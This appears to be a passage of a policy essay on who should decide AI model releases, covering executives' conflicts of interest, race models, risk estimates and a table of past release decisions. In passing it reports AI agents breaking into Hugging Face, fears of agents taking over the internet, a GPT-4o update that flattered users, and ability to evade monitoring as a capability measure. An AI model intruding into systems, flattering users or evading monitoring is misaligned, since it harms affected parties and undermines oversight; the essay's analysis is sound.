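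The chief executive's broad view comes largely from other people's reports, which a company could give to a different decision-maker. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes this for models that a company uses internally. A team of the company's technical and governance experts would write a report, and an independent board, possibly made up of outsiders, would make the final decision. The paper acknowledges that an external board may not be a complete solution if others can disband or overrule it.

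Independent members could also be poor judges. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, called the selection of Anthropic's five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Leaving the decision to a chief executive is a similar gamble on one person. A company could depend less on that person by having independent experts settle the risk estimate before the chief executive weighs it against other considerations.

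### Who pays for a refusal

A safety officer who could veto any release but had no responsibility for the company's income, staff or customers would be safest refusing whenever there was doubt. A disaster would ruin the officer's reputation, while a needless delay would do it little harm. But refusing might leave defenders of computer networks without a useful tool, and customers might move to a rival with weaker safeguards. A chief executive, who has to answer for the whole company, would take those losses seriously.

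Tetlock and Mellers use signal detection theory, which describes how people separate real signals from noise, to explain the underlying problem. In their example, analysts try to identify countries that are secretly developing nuclear weapons. Even the best analyst will make mistakes, because some innocent countries look suspicious and some guilty ones look innocent. Equally skilled analysts can set different thresholds for raising an alarm, and one who is desperate to avoid a miss will accept many false alarms.

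They also mention the risk that insulated experts will use lax oversight to pursue their own agenda. OpenAI may have had a similar worry about excessive caution, because in its framework it asks the SAG to make recommendations that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk of severe harm.

The same reasoning raises doubts about the chief executive, who feels the cost of a false alarm directly, while most of the harm from a miss would fall on people outside the company. Suppose a delay would cost $200 million and prevent a possible disaster that would do $200 billion of damage. If everyone's losses are counted, the delay is worthwhile when the chance of disaster is above 0.1%. But if only $20 billion of the losses would fall on the company, a chief executive who agreed on the evidence but counted only those losses would go ahead until the chance reached 1%, a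 threshold ten times as high.

Someone can also make sensible decisions about part of an organisation without running all of it. Tetlock and Mellers cite research finding that more independent central banks are better at managing the trade-off between unemployment and inflation. But central bankers have to consider both sides of that trade-off, whereas an officer told only to prevent disasters has no reason to consider the drawbacks of delay. A company could require the officer to weigh those drawbacks and give written reasons for each refusal. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who apparently has a veto but has no protection from dismissal, may have the opposite incentive and refuse too rarely.

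## Revenue, rivalry and equity as conflicts of interest

A chief executive who holds back a model gives up sales, may fall behind a rival, and may lose money on their own shares. Each of these pressures can exist without the others. An executive who owns no shares still needs sales to pay the company's computing bills, and one who does not care about money might release a model because a competitor is about to release a similar one.

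### What a delay costs

Anthropic offers the most detailed public figures, because it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the quarter before. A delayed launch would cost the company some of that growth, but most customers would keep paying for the models they already use. Another quarter of 45% growth would add about $7.6 billion, so a three-month delay that stopped growth completely would cost roughly that much in the quarter. The loss would be larger if existing customers left, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that they can do so at any time.

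The company's bills are much less flexible. Developers reserve computing capacity years ahead. In November, Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, came to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. If the payments are spread evenly, 90 days of them come to about $17 billion, slightly more than third-quarter revenue. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, calculates that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, although it pays only as they deliver it.

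Fixed costs help a company while it is growing but hurt it if growth stalls. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure. A year later, those costs were 55% of revenue. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) attributes the change to sales growing faster than the capacity the company had committed to in advance. If a long delay stopped that growth, the percentage would start to rise again, though Anthropic could still use some of the capacity for safety testing, research or its existing products.

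A single delay would not ruin Anthropic either. Mowshowitz estimates that it has $131 billion on hand, which would cover those obligations for well over a year even if it sold nothing. Investors' expectations are probably the stronger pressure. Mowshowitz described 45% growth in three months as "not good growth" and linked it to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals'. By his reading of prediction markets, the news lowered the company's value by about 4%. Wall Street expected a valuation of roughly $2 trillion, so a 4% drop would be $80 billion, about ten times the revenue in question.

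A chief executive can reduce this pressure by keeping the company private. OpenAI had filed confidentially for a listing by June 2026, but in September Sam Altman ruled one out for that year, citing AI safety (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*). He later said that OpenAI was ready to grow more slowly than it could, and that the mission would come before the share price after a listing. Asked what would happen if the shares fell because OpenAI missed its profit targets, he answered "Then it falls" (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*). Postponing a listing is costly, so it is better evidence of his priorities than a promise about a future share price. OpenAI's private investors also want a return, though.

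### Who bears the loss

Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, which makes risky releases look better to a company than they are for everyone else.

Suppose releasing a model would earn a company $3 billion but carry a 0.5% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The company can lose at most the $500 billion it is worth, so its expected loss (the loss multiplied by its probability) is $2.5 billion. A chief executive acting for the shareholders would therefore release the model. But society's expected loss is $5 billion, so society would be better off without the release.

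With these figures, the company would accept a risk of up to 0.6%, and society up to 0.3%. The example leaves out what customers gain beyond the price they pay. If that gain were worth more than $2 billion, society would want the release too, and a developer could fairly argue that critics forget this benefit. The two limits would still differ, because the company ignores half of the possible damage.

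Insurance could close some of the gap if insurers charged more for dangerous releases, since the company would then pay for the risk in advance. But Anthropic has warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident would be too large for any single insurer to cover, and possibly for the whole insurance industry (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A company worth several trillion dollars could in principle cover the whole disaster, but it would have to pay only if courts found it liable, and liability might be hard to establish if an attacker had used several companies' models.

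Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company wrote far less about the risks to everyone else. The imbalance isn't surprising, since a prospectus exists to inform investors. But it means that a chief executive preparing for a listing has to examine shareholders' possible losses in great detail and has no equivalent duty to examine the public's.

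### What the chief executives own

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, owned about 240.6 million shares on 30 September 2026, about 1.4% of the company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, valued them at $14.2 billion at the price in the last private funding round, and at $28.4 billion if Anthropic listed at $2 trillion. These values are rough, partly because investors in that round bought shares with extra rights. The founders will also receive a special share that carries votes but, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), no economic rights.

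Altman has no direct equity in OpenAI. He told Vanity Fair that he has a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment by Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run.

The other leading chief executives have quite different arrangements:

- Mark Zuckerberg takes a salary of $1 and receives no stock awards, according to Meta's 2025 proxy statement, the document a company sends shareholders before their annual vote. He already owned about 13% of Meta.
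- Elon Musk holds his interest in xAI through SpaceX, where he is the founder and largest shareholder.
- Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's parent company Alphabet, receives most of his pay in stock. Alphabet granted him about $218 million of it in 2022 and made part of the award depend on how its shares performed against those of other large companies.
- Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was not among the officers whose pay Alphabet disclosed in its 2025 proxy statement. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much he gains when Google's share price rises or his unit releases a model.

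Owning a small percentage of the company doesn't by itself remove the conflict. A smaller stake makes the decision less important to its owner, but it doesn't change which choice is more profitable. In the example above, a person with 1.4% would gain $42 million from the release and face an expected loss of $35 million. Someone with 14% would have ten times the gain and ten times the expected loss, and both would expect to profit from releasing.

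A person with $14 billion may have little reason to take a risk for another $7 million. A stock market listing that could double that fortune is a stronger temptation, and a delay just before the listing would be unusually expensive. The 90-day estimate that Sharma recommends would also cover how a delay affects pay, which matters to managers below the chief executive too.

Giving money away reduces an executive's conflict of interest less than it seems to, because an executive who wants to fund good causes still has a reason to want more money for them. Anthropic's co-founders, for example, have promised to donate most of their wealth, and Amodei has already moved 4.6 million shares into charitable funds.

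An executive with no equity avoids this calculation but may have other interests. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, raises the possibility that Altman's large personal investment portfolio creates conflicts. For instance, if a company he partly owns does business with OpenAI, OpenAI's growth could make him richer even if he holds no OpenAI shares. When the interviewer suggested that Altman did the job for power, he replied that this "would be closer to true", and he talked about having an impact and leaving a mark. Holding back a model could threaten those aims as well as financial ones.

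Altman now thinks that refusing equity was a mistake because it made people trust him less. A declared stake is easier to allow for than a motive that others have to guess, and shares give their owner something to lose if the company collapses, but they don't make the owner an impartial judge. Anthropic won't accept an outside reviewer of its Risk Reports if the reviewer or the reviewer's superiors have any financial interest in the company, although the chief executive who approves those reports has a stake worth $14.2 billion.

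### When a rival would cause the harm anyway

Now suppose a rival is about to release a similar model. If the first company holds back, any disaster its model would have caused still has an 80% chance of happening, because an attacker who can't use one model turns to the other. Releasing the model then adds only a fifth of the original risk.

| | Company counts its own losses | Executive counts everyone's losses | Executive counts everyone's losses, with a rival |
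|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from release | $3 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Added chance of disaster | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Loss in a disaster | $500 billion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Expected loss | $2.5 billion | $5 billion | $1 billion |
| Decision | Release | Hold back | Release |

Even an executive who cares about everyone's losses now releases the model. Taking away the executive's shares or bonus would make no difference, because the decision no longer depends on a private interest.

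The rival can reason the same way, so it releases too. Together the two models carry a 0.6% chance of disaster: 0.4% that either could have caused, and 0.1% from each alone. The expected harm is $6 billion. Each company correctly counts $1 billion as the harm its own release adds, but neither counts the $4 billion from the risk they share. Even if both earned the full $3 billion, their gains would only equal the harm. They would probably earn less, since they would sell similar products to the same customers, and in that case the world would be better off if both held back.

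The result also depends heavily on the 80%, which is only an estimate. In this example, release looks worthwhile if the executive puts the figure above 40%. Someone who would profit from the release has a reason to think badly of competitors.

### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this kind of rivalry mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 for no precautions and 1 for full precautions. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

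Two further quantities describe the race. Enmity, *e*, is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. The other, *μ*, is the upper limit on capability, which each team draws at random between 0 and *μ*. When *μ* is large, capabilities vary widely, so skill usually decides the race and a team gains little by skipping precautions.

The researchers looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount *d* raises its chance of winning by *d*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *es* to it, so the shortcut gains it *des*/*μ*. But each of the *n* teams wins one race in *n*, and the shortcut makes those victories more dangerous, at a cost of *d*/*n*. The gain and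 the cost balance when

*s* = *μ* / (*ne*),

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1.

With two teams, *μ* = 1 and full enmity, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the race ends in disaster half the time. With five such teams, the risk is 80%. Either halving the enmity between two teams or doubling *μ* brings them to full safety. More competitors therefore tend to make the race more dangerous, but how badly each team wants to stop the others from winning matters just as much.

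Knowing more about the competition can increase the risk. If the teams know everyone's capability, the leader's safety level can be no higher than its lead divided by the enmity. If it took any more care, the second team would have an incentive to reduce its own precautions and overtake. With full enmity, a team that leads by 0.3 is limited to a safety level of 0.3, and a team that is barely ahead can take almost no precautions. For two teams with *μ* = 1, the average risk rises from 50% to 67%.

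The model doesn't include money, so the danger can arise even among people who aren't trying to get rich. But the results depend on there being a single winner and one choice of safety level. Real AI companies sell competing products at the same time, and they can add safeguards after a release or win customers by being reliable. These differences would weaken the incentive to cut corners. The model also assumes that every team has the same motives. This assumption matters even more, because AI companies defend their rules about rivals by arguing that some developers are more responsible than others.

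### How competitors enter the frameworks

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written a version of this reasoning into their rules. Section 4.3 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its safeguards when a rival neglects its own, on three conditions: the change must not meaningfully increase overall risk, OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, with information to support that claim.

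The condition on overall risk requires the same comparison as the $1 billion estimate in the example, but OpenAI gives no number for what counts as a meaningful increase. The requirement to stay more protective would stop two companies with this rule from repeatedly undercutting each other, because neither could adopt weaker safeguards than the other. Both could still weaken their safeguards in response to a careless third company, as long as they stayed slightly more protective than it.

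OpenAI doesn't attach these conditions to ordinary reviews, in which the Safety Advisory Group also considers other companies' models. A rival's release could therefore make existing safeguards seem sufficient without OpenAI formally lowering its requirements or telling the public.

Anthropic's rules have changed more. Its first policy, in 2023, allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was bringing the world close to catastrophe. According to GovAI, the second version widened this exception to any case where a developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic's promise to pause was therefore already conditional. Many people took it as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

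Before version 3.0 in February 2026, Anthropic started with strong requirements that it could lower if rivals were careless. It now starts with more modest requirements that it expects to meet whatever rivals do, and promises more only if they do more or it has a clear lead. It kept its existing protections, but security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model became a recommendation for the whole industry rather than a promise by Anthropic.

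The current version, from July 2026, includes two promises to delay "highly capable" models, which could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

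The first promise covers a situation like that of the leader in the race model, who can be careful because the others are far behind. But a single careless competitor close behind Anthropic would release it from both promises, and the model predicts the greatest danger when the race is close. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, which leaves the decision to its executives and involves the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only if marginal risk plays a major role.

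### Whether a lone pause would help

Anthropic argues in its defence that if one developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but considered it likely enough to prepare for. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share filing as confirmation that it will take no step on its own to slow frontier AI development, except letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

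A second defence is that the old policy discouraged honesty. Reaching a higher threshold could have forced Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause, which gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached one. GovAI adds that a company using the old exception would have been tempted to call its added risk small even when it wasn't. Anthropic now promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from competitors' models.

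The race model supports the first defence less than one might expect. If one of five identical teams drops out, the risk of disaster falls from 80% to 75%. If one of two drops out, the other has nobody left to beat and can take full precautions. A team can also lower the risk by staying in the race and refusing to cut corners. If one of two teams publicly commits to full safety and the other then makes its best choice, the risk under the model's rules falls from 50% to about 12%, because the second team already has an advantage and needs fewer shortcuts to win.

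Anthropic's argument therefore holds only if the remaining developers are more reckless than Anthropic, or if the safety research it would give up by leaving is very valuable. Either may be true, but Anthropic earns billions by continuing to compete, so its own opinion of its rivals is weak evidence.

GovAI's researchers accept that the collective problem is real, but think that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a believable warning because it is expensive, and it might have pushed governments to act. Reporting high risk while carrying on is unlikely to have the same effect. The researchers also worry that other developers will copy the weaker promises without the extra disclosure that Anthropic introduced alongside them. Even so, they view the new policy fairly positively, because they had doubted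 that Anthropic would ever pause and preferred an honest rule to one it wouldn't follow.

If no company can safely stop alone, the obvious remedy is for them to stop together, which in the two-company example would mean an agreement or a law under which both hold back. Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Musk later backed him, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). GovAI argues that Anthropic's own reasoning should lead it to campaign harder for regulation, though Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, thinks sufficient regulation is unlikely. In the meantime, GovAI suggests that Anthropic could require its board to approve any release above a certain level of capability, a commitment that would demand little of the company and that it could keep whatever its rivals did.

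## Whether a chief executive who fears catastrophe is a safer decider

If no rule involves the board, the decision to release a model depends heavily on what the chief executive believes about the danger. Several heads of leading AI companies say the danger frightens them.

### What the five leaders have said

In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In May 2023 Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement from the non-profit Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That month Altman also co-wrote OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, which called for "strong public oversight" of the most powerful systems. He was more optimistic in April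 2026, when he imagined widespread flourishing in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), though he added that it "is not guaranteed". By 18 November he was warning that control could pass to AI by accident or design, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

On a podcast in October 2023, Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation at 10% to 25%, and at an Axios event in September 2025 he said 25%. His view on slowing down has changed more than his estimate. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two months later,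 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster. He argued that careful developers can make the risk very small.

Elon Musk called AI humanity's biggest existential threat in 2014. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in July he announced his own AI company, xAI. In 2024 he put the chance that AI would end humanity at 10% or 20%. When xAI launched its Grok 4 model in July 2025, he said that AI would probably turn out well, but that he would like to be alive to see it even if it didn't.

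Hassabis declined to put a number on the risk in a July 2025 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, but called it "non-zero" and probably "non-negligible". Mark Zuckerberg has been the least worried of the five. In 2017 he said it was irresponsible to spread doomsday scenarios about AI. But in a July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, he accepted that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it published.

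These estimates are hard to compare because "catastrophically wrong" could mean much less than the end of humanity. They also cover every developer over many years, so an executive who believes in a 25% chance of disaster still has to work out how dangerous a particular release is.

### How fear could make decisions safer

Since test results seldom settle whether a model is safe, executives also rely on what they already believe. Suppose a test produces a warning that is five times as likely with a dangerous model as with a safe one. An executive who previously thought the model had a 0.1% chance of being dangerous should now raise that estimate to 0.5%. One who started at 10% should raise it to 36%, and is far more likely to order another month of testing.

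After the Hugging Face break-in, Amodei argued that every developer should act as if it had happened to them, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet. A sceptic could have dismissed the break-in as one company's mistake, since nobody was hurt and the damage was small.

A worried executive may also count harms the company would never have to pay for. In the earlier example of a $1 trillion disaster, that would halve the risk the executive was willing to accept. But an executive could fear a catastrophe mainly because it would destroy the company, rather than out of concern for the victims.

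Amodei also writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies usually then become more interested in the practice. He adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Both claims are plausible, but Amodei is describing his own company.

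Research on other industries supports the idea that executives' personal sense of danger affects what their companies do. *What Doesn't Kill You Will Only Make You More Risk-Loving* (Bernile, Bhagwat and Rau, 2017) compared American chief executives by how deadly the natural disasters were in the counties where they grew up. Those who had lived through the deadliest disasters ran their companies more cautiously, while those who had lived through milder ones took more risks than executives who had lived through none, perhaps because they had learned that disasters are survivable. If AI executives respond similarly, a series of incidents that do little damage could lead them to take more risks.

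### Fear as a reason to race

An executive who fears AI may conclude that the safest course is to build it before someone careless does. *Governance of superintelligence* gave two reasons why OpenAI was building the technology, one of which was that stopping its development would be difficult and risky. Amodei writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first.

Suppose an executive believes the chance of catastrophe is 10% if their own company leads the field and 20% if a rival leads. Racing makes the company much more likely to lead, but the haste adds three percentage points to the risk whichever company leads.

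| | Go slowly | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the company leads | 20% | 60% |
| Risk if the company leads | 10% | 13% |
| Risk if the rival leads | 20% | 23% |
| Overall risk | 18% | 17% |

On these beliefs, racing is slightly safer. If every risk in the table is doubled, the totals become 36% for going slowly and 34% for racing, so the executive still races despite being more frightened. The decision depends on how much safer the executive thinks the company is than its rival. If the company's own risk is really 15% when it goes slowly and 18% when it races, the totals are 19% and 20%, and racing is more dangerous.

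In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, believing that a rival's victory would be a disaster counts as enmity, and enmity leads every team to take fewer safety precautions.

Amodei would object to this description. By a "Race to the Top" he means setting an example that market pressure leads others to follow, and he expressly rejects rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he concedes that the strategy works better for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field. He also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Whether that condition has been met depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, which outsiders cannot check.

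### Confidence in one's own company

Most people who think AI is too dangerous to build would not take a job building it. The chief executives of AI companies are therefore selected, to some extent, for believing they can manage the danger, however large they think it is.

Malmendier and Tate (2008), in *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, studied how this kind of self-confidence affects business decisions, using data on 394 large American companies from 1980 to 1994. They classed chief executives as overconfident if they held valuable stock options until the last year before the options expired. An executive's wealth and career are already tied to the company, so it usually makes sense to cash in such options early and invest elsewhere.

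The odds that overconfident executives would buy another company were 65% higher than for their peers. When they announced an acquisition, the buyer's share price fell by an average of 0.90%, compared with 0.12% for other executives. The difference in acquisitions was largest at companies that could pay without raising outside money, which suggests that having to persuade outside funders restrained overconfident executives.

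The study is observational, and some executives may have kept their stock options for other reasons. Buying a company also differs from releasing a dangerous model. Still, the finding is relevant to the weak point in the racing calculation, where executives have to estimate their own company's superiority. A board that avoids confident executives would also give up some advantages. *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?* (Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh, 2012) found that companies with overconfident CEOs got more patents, and more citations to those patents, from the same research spending.

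### Whether past caution licenses later risk

Moral licensing is the idea that people who have done something good feel freer to do something worse. A chief executive who has delayed one model might feel entitled to rush the next.

Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin (2009) asked students to write a short story about themselves using either positive words, such as "caring" and "generous", or neutral words. Afterwards the students could pledge money to charity. Those who had used the positive words pledged $1.07 on average, while those who had used neutral words pledged $2.71.

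The result has not held up well. Blanken and colleagues (2014) tried three times to replicate experiments from that paper, with 105, 150 and 940 participants, and found no licensing effect. A year later, Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg combined 91 studies of moral licensing and found a fairly small effect of 0.31 standard deviations. But journals are more likely to publish positive results. When Kuper and Bott (2019) corrected for this, one method reduced the effect to 0.18 and another to about zero.

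*License to Ill* (Ormiston and Wong, 2013) examined 49 large American firms and found that socially responsible behaviour tended to precede irresponsible behaviour, especially where the chief executive made a public show of being moral. This is close to the worry about AI companies, but the sample is small, and a correlation can't show what the executives were thinking.

Moral licensing is therefore a weak reason to distrust a cautious executive. A reputation for caution could still do harm if it led directors, journalists and regulators to check the executive's company less closely.

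### What worried leaders will commit to

Within hours of each other on 30 November 2026, Amodei and Altman published proposals to limit AI progress. Altman wrote OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, with Greg Brockman, the company's president. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

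Under Altman and Brockman's proposal, developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. But Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two men didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They left it to society to decide how far AI should surpass people. In 2023 Altman had also wanted the public to set the bounds, and admitted that OpenAI did not yet know how to design a process for this.

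They suggested perplexity as the measure, which reflects how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of this number, so lower is better for both.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve, but objected to using loss alone as a limit. His first objection was that loss misses what models learn through reinforcement learning after pretraining. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, about 0.90, but scored 127 and 149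 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also objects that a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He thinks a limit could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. He would add measures of a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

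The GPT-4.5 example makes the first objection convincing. But neither company named a level at which it would stop, and a better set of measures does not provide that limit.

Amodei recommended that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. Anthropic will wait 14 days, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), though he said the company might lengthen the period. The gap roughly indicates how much of his own advice he will follow while rivals are free to ignore it. Amodei describes such measures as first steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time", so for now it could drop them more easily than a rule in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which only the board can change.

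### Telling sincere caution from useful talk

Warnings about AI can help the company that makes them by making its products seem powerful, attracting staff who care about safety, and possibly leading to regulation that suits it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who studies the writings of technology executives, believes that Amodei is sincere but still doesn't want to rely on him. Karpf argues that Amodei's concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since he wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Altman, whose sincerity Karpf doubts, did put off OpenAI's listing that month and cited safety, so in this case how sincere each man sounded was a poor guide to what he would do.

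An action is better evidence of sincerity if only a sincere person would find it worthwhile. OpenAI's release of its loss figures is a modest example, because it revealed the company's progress to competitors. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanked OpenAI for accepting "a real cost to itself".

Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, is harder to interpret. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the delay gives up no current sales, because the model has not been trained yet. Investors also did not punish the company on the day of the announcement. Its shares rose 15.9%, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), though something else may have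 caused the rise.

Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety by January. If he extended it after a rival had released a stronger model, while the share price was falling and no new incident was pressuring him to wait, that would be good evidence that he is sincere. Starting on time would be weak evidence either way, because the safety work might be finished. It would be stronger evidence if Anthropic published beforehand what the work had to achieve.

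A chief executive could offer stronger evidence that their fear is sincere by giving up some authority. OpenAI and Anthropic both attach the power to decide to the post, and the next person to hold it may be less worried. Someone who believes there is a 25% chance of catastrophe has good reason to fear both that successor and their own judgment under commercial pressure, so they should want somebody else to have a veto that no chief executive can take back. An executive who keeps the power may still be sincere, because they may trust the board even less than themselves.

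## What chief executives have released and withheld

A chief executive gives up little by issuing a public warning, so decisions about specific models are better evidence of how executives use their authority. But published accounts of these decisions rarely identify who made them. The table below uses "company only" for cases where the accounts name the developer but not the person who decided.

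| Date | Decision | Who decided, on the public record |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Anthropic held back its first Claude | Dario Amodei, by a press account |
| February 2023 | Meta gave researchers the weights of LLaMA | Company only |
| March 2023 | Google launched Bard | A group of senior leaders |
| May 2024 | OpenAI launched GPT-4o after rushed tests | Company only; a lawsuit alleges Sam Altman |
| March 2025 | Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before its safety documentation | Company only |
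| July 2025 | OpenAI delayed an open-weight model | Company only; Altman announced it |
| January 2026 | xAI restricted Grok's image tool after an outcry | Company only |
| April 2026 | Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners | Company only |
| June 2026 | Anthropic released Fable 5 and declined to withdraw it | Company only; Amodei joined later talks |
| August 2026 | OpenAI paused training and held its largest run | Company only; Altman defended it |
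| September 2026 | OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra | Company only |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Company only; its head of safety systems explained it |

### Early cases at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic opened Claude to the public the following March. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic explained that it had held Claude back to avoid speeding up progress in AI capabilities, and had begun releasing it once the gap with the best public models had narrowed. In Time magazine in 2024, Billy Perrigo described the decision to withhold Claude as Amodei's.

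The delay was probably expensive for Anthropic, which gave up its chance to be first. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch. The delay also gained only a limited amount of time, because there was much less reason to hold Claude back once a competitor had gone ahead.

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski (2024) reported in the Washington Post that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risk into about a week and had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners. In the system card it published in August, it rated the model's overall risk as medium, a level at which its rules at the time allowed release.

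The people who spoke to the Post blamed the company's leaders in general. In a lawsuit filed in August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, allege that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for testing. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death. If the allegation is true, it is the most direct example of a chief executive using final authority against the advice of safety staff, but so far it is only the plaintiffs' claim.

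A company can correct a bad release more easily when it runs the model itself. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter users excessively. Some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but the company released it because its measurements and user trials looked good. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI would have had no such remedy for the open-weight model it planned to publish that July. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reports that Altman postponed the launch a week beforehand so that staff could do more safety tests. Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, explained, "This one can't be deprecated." The company published the model on 5 August, a few weeks later than planned.

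### Mythos and Fable at Anthropic

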